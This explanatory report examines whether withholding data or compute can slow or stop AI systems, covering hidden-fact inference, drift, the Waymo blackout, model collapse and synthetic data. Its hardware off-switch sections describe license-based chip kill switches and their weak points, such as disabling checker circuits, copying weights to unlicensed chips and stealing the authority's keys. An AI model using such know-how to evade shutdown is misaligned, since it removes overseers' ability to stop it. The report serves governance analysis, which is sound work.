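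There is also a formal argument that restricting information restricts power. *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, another LessWrong post, builds on a result about controllers, devices that act on a system to bring it into a desired state. In symbols,

ΔH ≤ ΔH₀ + I

ΔH is the number of bits by which the controller reduces uncertainty about the system's state. It can't exceed ΔH₀ + I, where ΔH₀ is the most the controller could achieve without observing the system and I is the number of bits it gathers. Each bit withheld therefore lowers this limit by one bit. But ΔH₀ can be large. For example, braking hard stops a car whatever its speed, and many ways of doing damage need just as little information.

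The apple exchange supports a narrow case for data control: a system cannot know which of two theories is true if it has never received the evidence needed to separate them. titotal admits that no real AI would be as constrained as one that has seen only two frames. By the time anyone thinks of restricting a language model, it has read trillions of tokens, including the results of experiments that took people centuries. Data control then depends on whether the model can work out a missing fact from everything else it has read.

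### Hints left in the training data

Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), using models that are now several generations old. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distances and directions of five unnamed places from known cities. One of the places, "City 50337", was Paris. No statement named Paris, every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorized figures. They trained each of ten models on about 5,000 statements per place.

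The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The models gave the right answers more often than they gave those same answers when asked about the other places. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements directly into the question, without letting the model reason step by step, it essentially failed. The models had apparently combined the hints during training and stored the result in their weights.

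This directly challenges the slowing claim, because a developer could delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. An important limit of the experiment is that GPT-3.5 had already been trained on where Paris is and what Parisians eat, so it only had to connect a new label to those facts. If a developer also removed the background information, the model would have much less to connect.

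The ability was also unreliable. In another task, the models failed to learn some of the mathematical functions they had to discover from examples of inputs and outputs. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so the problem may grow with more capable models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) lists related findings, including that some models could describe a behavior after being fine-tuned to display it.

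### Data compared with computing power

If data is hard to withhold, governments might do better to control something else. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for the chips and data centers on which developers train and run models. They rate each ingredient of AI on four properties:

| | Computing power | Data | Trained model |
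|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, but they have concrete reasons behind them. The data centers that train leading models use enormous amounts of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the relevant size existed in 2023. Authorities can count chips and measure their speed. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

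A resource is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Whoever has a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and nobody else can use it while one person is using its full capacity. Once data is published, however, anyone can easily download and copy it, and the copies remain after the original disappears. This is known as the copy problem. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption. Sastry and colleagues still give data a medium rating for excludability, because its owners can keep it private before publication. Unpublished laboratory records are therefore much easier to control than the public web.

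Unlike withholding training data, cutting the power to a data center stops a model that is already running there. But this advantage shrinks once the model's weights spread. Sastry and colleagues warn that individual copies need relatively little computing power, so the computers running them are extremely difficult to find. They therefore want governments to oversee the development of leading models as well as their use.

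Control over computing power also has a mixed record. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, yet *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that even some leading supporters of the policy do not expect it to keep China from developing frontier models. It cites two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as partial evidence. Chip controls, too, may slow a country down without stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the main policies relying on hardware controls assume, without demonstrating it, that such controls are technically feasible.

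*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust to manage training data. It accepts that governments can control physical hardware more easily than data, but warns that stronger intervention could cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Its example is a national research cloud, where the government pays for computing power. Restricting other people's access to it would have different costs, some of which would fall on the people restricted.

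The features that make chips easy to control also make them easy to monopolize. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a resource this easy to meter and withhold tends to end up controlled by states and large firms. Sastry and colleagues also list concentration of power among the dangers of their approach, along with threats to privacy. Federated learning could weaken control over both data and chips. Participants train a shared model by computing updates on their own machines and averaging the results, so neither the data nor, in principle, the computing power has to be in one place.

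Gupta and colleagues object that thresholds based on computing power miss capable small models. They think that rules based on data will last longer and could draw on existing laws about sensitive data. Sastry and colleagues concede part of this. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, and they acknowledge that a specialized model could be dangerous without using much computing power. A model that designs pathogens might be an example. Training it would use too little electricity to attract notice, and the data might well be the hardest ingredient to obtain, provided that nobody had published it.

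## What happens to a running system when its data stops

A model with fixed weights computes the same function whether or not anyone is still gathering training data. A chatbot may answer the same question in different ways because its software usually picks each token partly at random, but the same input still produces the same token probabilities.

The accuracy of the outputs can change, however, because accuracy also depends on the world. Let P_t stand for the mix of inputs and correct answers that a model meets at time t. Its average error is

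E(t) = average of ℓ(f(w, x), y), with (x, y) drawn from P_t

where y is the correct answer and ℓ measures how far the output is from it. The function f does not depend on t. The error rises only if P_t moves away from the data that set the weights. Ending the supply of training data could therefore disable a fixed model only through drift, and only if drift is fast and severe enough.

### Systems that keep learning

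Some systems learn while they run, repeating the training step on each new batch of data. If the data stops, the updates stop too. The system keeps running as a fixed model with its latest weights, but it can no longer adapt.

Few language models learn continually at present. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's models are largely static because learning new tasks often makes a model worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It also warns that a continually learning model could pass its safety tests and later drift into unsafe behavior, either because malicious users feed it poisoned data or because new learning accidentally erases its safety training. Cutting off data would stop that drift but preserve whatever the system had already learned, so it would have to happen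 before the unsafe behavior developed.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested ways to keep language models up to date. They trained models with 3 billion weights on web text from May 2013, then updated them month by month with 113 later collections, ending in July 2024. Models that saw only the newest text forgot much of the older material. When the researchers mixed old text into each update, the models nearly matched a series retrained from scratch about every two years, while using 2.6 times less computing.

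Keeping a model current by this method therefore requires old data as well as new. A developer that had to delete its archive would find updates harder, even with plenty of new text. The effect varies by subject, since old text helped with mathematics but made models worse at fast-changing subjects such as PyTorch, a programming library.

### How fast accuracy decays

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how models age. They trained four standard kinds of model, from a simple linear formula to a neural network, on each of 32 datasets. The datasets covered the weather in Basel, patient delays at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks.

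They then simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some time afterward. They compared the two errors:

E_rel = MSE(t₀ + ΔT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ is the date of training and ΔT is the model's age. A value of 2 means the error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues found that accuracy declined with age in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset they tested. They had chosen data without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first, so sudden shocks do not explain the result. But the 91 percent figure does not measure how much accuracy declined. Some models of hospital and weather data kept almost the same error for several years. In one case, a neural network worked well for a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear model trained on the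 same data stayed accurate. Someone trying to disable a system by cutting off its data would not know in advance which of these outcomes to expect.

These were small models that each predicted a single number. Language models age too, as Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, showed by training models with 411 million weights on web text from one year at a time. For a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t, they calculated

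ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The extra loss, compared with a model trained on text from the test year, grew smoothly as the gap between the training and test years widened, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text. Some of this increase may come from how the text was gathered rather than from changes in what people write. The sharpest yearly change in the mix of subjects came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three text collections in the study, expanded its coverage.

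Thomas and colleagues also measured the value of fresh data for classifying the causes of software vulnerabilities. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a fixed number of expert-labeled examples. Taking all the examples from the latest year, instead of from every earlier year, raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.63 percentage points. This is a rough indication of how much accuracy a developer might lose without recent examples.

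The steepest declines come from questions about the news. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated more than 31,000 questions from articles published between 2020 and 2024 and put them to models that are now several generations old. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7 to 50.7 percent over the period, which is about what guessing would achieve. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it fell from 58.3 to 51.7 percent. The multiple-choice results varied widely from model to model:

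| Model and end of its training data | Accuracy on 2020 news | Accuracy on 2024 news | Average yearly change before training data ended | Average yearly change afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | 76.9% | 61.8% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 70.6% | 51.6% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, March 2023 | 52.4% | 47.0% | −2.2% | −1.3% |

The yearly changes are relative, so a fall from 50 to 45 percent counts as 10 percent.

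GPT-4 lost nearly a fifth of its accuracy per year, but the test exaggerates how much the model deteriorated. GPT-4 can draw on memory to answer questions about events before April 2023, but it has to predict later events, which people also find difficult. Much of the drop comes from this change from recall to prediction. Some models also refused to make predictions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers.

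Live input can make up for much of the missing training data. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article containing the answer, accuracy rose to around 90 percent. Most models still did somewhat worse on later articles, which the researchers attribute to outdated knowledge of language and the world.

### Where decay does not appear

Models may keep their ability to reason even as their factual knowledge goes out of date. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months and used a language model to turn their theorems into 1,643 questions, each needing more than five steps to solve. They tested eight models on questions from papers published before and after each model's training data ended. Average accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher on the later questions.

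The later questions may just have been a little easier. But the researchers also removed words from the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks, which is easier for a model that has seen the text before. The models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers published after their training data ended.

Ending the supply of training data would weaken a system that needs current facts much more than one that can work out an answer from the question it receives. This matters for data control because many of the abilities that worry people, such as planning or writing software, depend heavily on reasoning.

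More capable models can also do worse on newer material. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on questions about legislation, cites earlier experiments in which newer models were better overall but often declined faster on questions about the future. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were worse at matching citations to sources for more recent scientific papers. The same models did better on more recent news questions, but those questions end in 2020, so they don't test what happens after training data ends.

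### Why a less accurate system can be more dangerous

A system that has drifted keeps acting on its outputs, and so do the people who rely on it. *HALLMARK* (2026) gives an example from models that check whether the references in a paper are real. Four of the models had false alarm rates 35 to 62 percentage points higher on 448 references from 2024 and 2025, which were partly or wholly newer than the models' training data. An editor who trusted one of these models could wrongly accuse authors of inventing their sources.

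The age of the training data explains only part of these errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 60 percent of the references, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended at about the same time, wrongly flagged 25 percent. *HALLMARK* attributes the difference to training done after pretraining. Two Claude models changed much less than the four worst performers. A cutoff may therefore seriously damage one model but barely affect another with equally old data.

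Drift can also be hard to see. In some of Vela and colleagues' tests, the typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad predictions widened. An operator who checked only the typical error would think the model was fine, even as its worst mistakes became worse. In a system that schedules patients or directs traffic, this hidden decline is more dangerous than an obvious breakdown, which would prompt someone to take over.

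Lower accuracy would sometimes protect people. A surveillance system with old photographs might identify fewer of its targets, but it might also identify the wrong people, and it would keep doing so until someone turned it off. The person who cuts off the data can't control which errors drift causes.

### When live input stops

Cutting live input can take effect immediately. The system's response then depends on how engineers programmed it to handle missing information. It might wait, use the last value it received, switch to another source or shut down. Some drones keep flying when they lose their radio link because their makers designed them to.

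A large test came on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to nearly a third of the city and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's robotaxis still had their cameras, lidar and radar, but they had lost one useful live input, the color of the traffic light.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a traffic signal that has lost power as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. On the day of the blackout, they crossed more than 7,000 such signals. According to the company's testimony, reported in The Voice of San Francisco, the cars managed the early part of the blackout without much difficulty. By evening they were sending more requests than the remote staff could handle, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

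Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. That may have made it harder for some cars to contact the staff, but Waymo blames the number of requests.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority published an account of a city hearing on the incident in March 2026. It reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency crews. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled cars also hindered the response to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

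Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), but the number of cars involved is less certain because one car can stop more than once. In January, Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city also had trouble reaching the company. Its dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold.

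This is evidence that missing information can stop a trained system, although these cars stopped because Waymo had programmed them to ask for help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and request assistance when they are unsure what to do. He saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

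The blackout was also an unreliable and dangerous way to stop machines. Cars still made thousands of crossings, while others stopped where they could do the most harm. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the industry's standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. A car that simply pauses in a traffic lane should not meet it.

Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to its depots in groups. This was a much safer way to stop them, but a car without a connection could not have received the instruction. Cutting off all data to the cars would therefore have removed the best way to stop them safely.

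Since then, the company has made its cars less dependent on outside confirmation. Wang quotes a Waymo director as saying that the company can now tell the fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should keep traffic moving in the next blackout, and it also means that the same delay in human answers would stop fewer cars. Companies will usually have good reasons to make such changes, since their customers want services that keep working when something fails.

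### Building a system to need a signal

The claim that cutting off data will stop a system is strongest when engineers have designed the system to turn off when it stops receiving data, as the European rule for remote-controlled machines requires. A dead man's switch on a train works in a similar way, applying the brakes if the driver collapses and releases the control.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, has proposed something similar for AI chips. Under its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), each advanced data center chip would contain a security module that checks for an operating license and blocks the chip if the license has expired. The license is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a comparable scheme, which governments could introduce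 if the risks from AI justified it or if they were dealing with people they did not trust.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains why a license is better than an off signal for stopping a chip. Nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, disconnected from the internet, and physically shielded. The authority does not need to find or reach a licensed chip, because the chip stops unless its owner obtains a renewal.

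In Petrie's design, thousands of small circuits on each chip check for permission separately. Each circuit works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the circuit's usage allowance is zero.
2. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority.
3. The authority returns a license that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old license twice.
4. The circuit verifies the license and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
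5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Each circuit controls a small but essential function, such as routing data from one part of the chip to another. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

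The delay before the chip stops is easy to calculate. If the remaining allowance is A operations and the chip performs r operations per second, it runs for another

T = A / r

seconds. A small allowance makes the cutoff faster, but it also makes lawful users more vulnerable to a network failure or a problem at the authority. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which would leave time to restore communication by other means. That might be fast enough to interrupt a training run that takes months, but it is far too slow for an emergency that develops in minutes.

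The license is a signal to the chip and contains nothing that the model learns from or uses to answer a question. It therefore controls computing power, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* accurately describes the proposal as cutting off the computing resources that an AI system would need. The claim that cutting off data stops a running system is true for systems on licensed chips, but not for machine learning systems in general.

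It would also take a lot of work. CNAS notes that many chips already have some of the necessary features, but commercial versions are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. Governments would have to track who owns the chips and inspect some of them for tampering. The few countries that supply the most advanced chips would also need to agree to build in the mechanism.

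Even then, older chips would keep running without a license. Petrie points out that designing new hardware takes years, and replacing what people already own takes even longer. CNAS wants to apply the mechanism mainly to data center chips, so a small model on a laptop usually wouldn't be covered. If someone copied a larger model from licensed chips to unlicensed ones, the license would not control that copy.

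The authority is another weak point. Anyone who stole its secret keys could issue unlimited licenses, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping secure backups and requiring several independent parties to approve the use of the keys. These precautions would make theft and sabotage harder, but the authority would still have to recognize when a system had become dangerous. If it renewed licenses automatically, a harmful system that nobody had noticed would keep receiving permission to run.

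Remote shutdown also faces political resistance. Nvidia, which designs many of the leading AI chips, has called for "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would require companies to verify that advanced chips remain in authorized locations. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

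## Whether systems can improve without data from people

Control over data could still slow AI if future models need people to keep supplying it. Eric Holloway holds a strong version of this idea, claiming that only humans can create the information that powers AI. Researchers have tested the idea by training systems on problems the systems set themselves, on the output of earlier models, or only on web pages whose owners permit it.

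### Learning from the rules of a game

Training needs a signal that shows whether an output was good. When a model learns to predict text, the signal is the next word that a person wrote. A game can supply a signal without any human examples, because its rules determine which moves are legal and who has won.

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go without records of human games. An earlier version, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by learning from such records. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played against itself. Training adjusted it to predict the winner of each game and to favor the moves that looked strongest after a search of possible continuations. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

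AlphaGo Zero learned Go without records of human games, so withholding them would not have slowed it. But a computer can score a finished game of Go exactly, which nobody can do with an essay or a peace negotiation. Mathematics and programming fall in between. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one or run code to see if it works, so developers use such problems for trial-and-error training, though they usually still need people to write or collect the problems.

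### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed that requirement as well. Their language model writes problems about short computer programs, and software that runs the programming language Python checks the answers. Each problem involves a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). A round of training works like this:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program with an input.
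2. Python runs the program to find the output. The system discards programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice.
3. The model tries to solve problems of three kinds. It predicts an output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or reconstructs a program from examples of what it does.
4. Python checks each answer by running the code.
5. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for writing problems of a useful difficulty.

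To measure difficulty, the system has the model attempt each problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for writing the problem is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

The model earns a reward of 0.75 for writing a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves in seven. It earns nothing for trivial or impossible problems, since it would learn nothing from them. As the model improves, it has to write harder problems to earn the same reward.

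The researchers supplied one example to start with, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that the method would work without it. They then tested the models on standard programming and mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
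| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-weight Qwen model improved most in mathematics, from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practiced only on code. It averaged 1.8 points more than the best rival of its size, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. But it had started from the coding version of Qwen, and the rival had started from a different version. When Zhao and colleagues started from the rival's version, their method scored about 46.8, against the rival's 48.6. Problems the model made itself were therefore about as useful as human ones, and sometimes more useful.

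The method still depends on a great deal of human work. Every starting model had already been pretrained on text and code, much of it written by people. People also designed Python, chose the three kinds of problem and wrote the instructions. Llama gained only 3.2 points from its own problems, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human ones, which suggests that the starting model matters. A developer that lost access to new human data could keep improving a capable model this way, but the method has not produced such a model from scratch.

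Problems that a model writes for itself also leave regulators with less to inspect. Most rules on data would require a developer to report where its training material came from, and here the developer would report that the model wrote it. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment".

### Model collapse

Most of what language models write has no answer that a program can check. If developers ran short of human text and trained each model on unchecked output from the one before, the models could get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare things disappear from the output first, and eventually it bears little resemblance to the original data.

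The main cause is chance. Suppose a text contains 1,000 words, and one unusual word appears once. A perfect model learns how often each word appears and writes 1,000 new words by drawing at random from those frequencies. The probability that the unusual word never appears is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If it is missing, the next model cannot learn that the word exists, so the loss is permanent. If it survives, it faces the same risk in the next generation. The approximate chance that a word has vanished is:

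| Appearances in the original text | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

This happens even though each model copies the frequencies perfectly. Real models add further errors because they may be too simple to represent the data and because training never fits it exactly.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on a small language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

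With no original text after the first round, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The models had still kept much of what they learned, since the perplexity before any fine-tuning was 115. When each round included a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

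Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight different definitions of it. These range from synthetic data making a model even slightly worse to the model's error growing without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on developers throwing away all their earlier data after each generation, which real developers have no reason to do. But the researchers take the loss of rare cases seriously, partly because it could hurt minority groups.

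### Keeping the human data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They worked out the result exactly for a simple linear model, in which each generation learns from data that earlier generations produced. If c is the error of the first model, the error of the nth is

replacing: E(n) = c × n

adding: E(n) = c × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

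After ten generations, replacing the data has multiplied the error by 10, while adding to the data has multiplied it by about 1.55. With adding, the multiple never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow, because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data and so each new batch's random errors have less influence.

Language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 125 million weights on short children's stories. Error rose in each generation when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept everything. Using a larger set of purely synthetic stories slowed the rise in error but did not prevent it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the test did not show what happens to the full variety of human writing. In a separate test with pictures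 of faces, error still rose slowly when the researchers kept the old data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

A developer with an archive of human text can therefore avoid the worst form of collapse even if nobody supplies any more, but avoiding collapse does not by itself improve the system. In the linear model, the error never falls below that of the first generation, because data from an earlier model contains no new information about the world. Any improvement must come from another source, such as a checker, a stronger model or better use of the original text.

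Other results show that synthetic data can limit improvement or lead to collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which synthetic data making up as little as 0.1 percent of the total can stop a model from getting better as its training set grows. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that adding new real data at each step prevents collapse only if developers give that data enough weight. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone. Collapse is also a risk on tasks where a program could check the answers. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites an experiment on logical expressions, which a program can verify, where the share of synthetic data best predicted collapse.

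### Synthetic data in practice

Developers often train on human documents that a model has rewritten, rather than on a random sample of a model's output, which they rarely use. Rewriting changes the wording and keeps the content. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested training on rewritten documents, using more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights.

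Models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training only on rewritten text was no better than training only on web text. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch was notably worse, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse than web text alone. Kang and colleagues saw signs of collapse with the textbook mixtures but not with the rewritten text.

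These results are evidence against the idea that a tiny amount of synthetic data stops progress, but they cover only one generation. The web text was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad writing. Larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well, so the results may not extend to leading models.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, studied what happens when human text is scarce. They gave each model only a tenth of the text that would have been ideal for its size. A second model rewrote this text or turned it into other forms, such as questions and answers. Training rewarded the second model for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing material that the first model had not yet learned.

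Without rewriting, a developer can only train the model on the same text again, which soon stops helping. Rewriting substituted for 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens of fresh human text as repetition did. Models with 1.1 billion and 2 billion weights did better when trained on rewritten text than on an equivalent amount of fresh text. However, the rewriting model had been through its own pretraining, so some of its knowledge may have entered the rewritten text despite the reward for faithfulness. The experiment shows how a developer with a trained model can stretch a small supply of text, but it is weaker evidence about a developer that starts with nothing.

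Companies already use synthetic training data on a large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text and 800 billion of code. This weakens any plan to slow AI by withholding new text, because developers can get much more out of the text they already have. But people wrote the original pages, so withholding text would have worked better before developers built their archives.

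### When websites refuse

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the request. *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that a study of 14,000 web domains found restrictions of up to 45 percent on the sources behind some training datasets.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what developers lose by obeying website owners who refuse AI crawlers. The researchers took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every page whose owner refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut 8 percent of the tokens, mostly from sites about news, science and technology, and health. Among the 20 sites with the most blocked pages, at least one had refused ByteDance's crawler by 2021. Sites in this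 group began refusing OpenAI's crawler in mid-2023, and by mid-2024 some were also blocking several other large companies.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the refused text averaged 42.8 percent and the other model 42.5 percent. When they also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, about 4 percent of what remained, the average was 42.6 percent. The model trained without the refused text was worse than the other at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims altered to mislead it.

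To look for losses by subject, the researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and continued its training for another 100 billion. One version saw only permitted pages. Others also saw blocked pages on one subject:

| Test | Permitted pages only | With blocked pages on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| News from Reuters | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Facts that change over time | 52.8% | 54.1% (news pages) |
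| Biomedical research | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Public health and scientific claims | 44.5% | 46.9% (medical pages) |
| School and introductory college science | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Only the medical losses were consistent enough for Fan and colleagues to treat them as real. The difference in the score on changing facts may be due to chance, since adding blocked pages on mathematics and science moved that score almost a point in the other direction.

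Copying explains part of the result. Removing blocked sites only reduced the share of documents that had a long passage in common with the New York Times from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, because other sites had republished the articles. The newspaper could refuse crawlers on its own site but could not remove the copies. Blocking did protect some information, since the score on questions about the newspaper's articles fell from 28.9 to 27.5 percent.

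As in the simulated data strikes, the remaining data covered most of what the models would have learned from the missing data. This makes refusal by individual publishers a weak way to slow general progress. An 8 percent cut is too small to predict the effect of a refusal by almost everyone. Results from models with 1.5 billion weights also can't establish how much a larger model would lose, since larger models memorize more of their training data.

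### How much human text is left

If developers used up the public supply, each new page would become more valuable and give its owner more power. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 5 percent of the central estimate. Elon Musk nevertheless said in January 2025 that developers had used up the supply the year before.

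Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80 percent chance that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date back because carefully filtered web pages had proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models can train on the same text several times without much harm. These two findings multiplied the estimated supply by roughly 10 to 25. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well developers use text, and methods such as rewriting it could push the date back again.

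The forecast period has begun, but the training sets that developers have documented are far smaller than the estimated stock. K2-Horizon's 22 trillion pretraining tokens, for example, equal about 7 percent of the central estimate. Leading companies may use more, but they seldom disclose what they train on. Training sets have also grown less steadily than the forecast assumed. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computing power for pretraining than its predecessor, according to the news site Transformer.

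Yu and Xiong wrote in May 2026 that leading developers were moving into a period when text rather than computing power limits pretraining. They relied partly on the 2024 forecast, so their claim does not independently confirm it. Villalobos and colleagues expect that developers could still train larger models on the same text after the stock of text runs out. This could bring gains equal to those from 100 times more computing power before progress leveled off. They also expect companies to spend more on finding substitutes as text becomes scarce.

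### Where people are still needed

A lack of human data limits systems least on tasks whose results can be checked easily and accurately, such as writing code that passes tests or solving a mathematics problem with a known answer. A model that already has basic skills can produce its own practice material. It can also give better answers without further training. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with 4 billion weights that matched a larger OpenAI reasoning model, o3-mini, by repeatedly combining its own attempts at an answer. This method takes more computing power but no new data, so withholding text would not prevent it.

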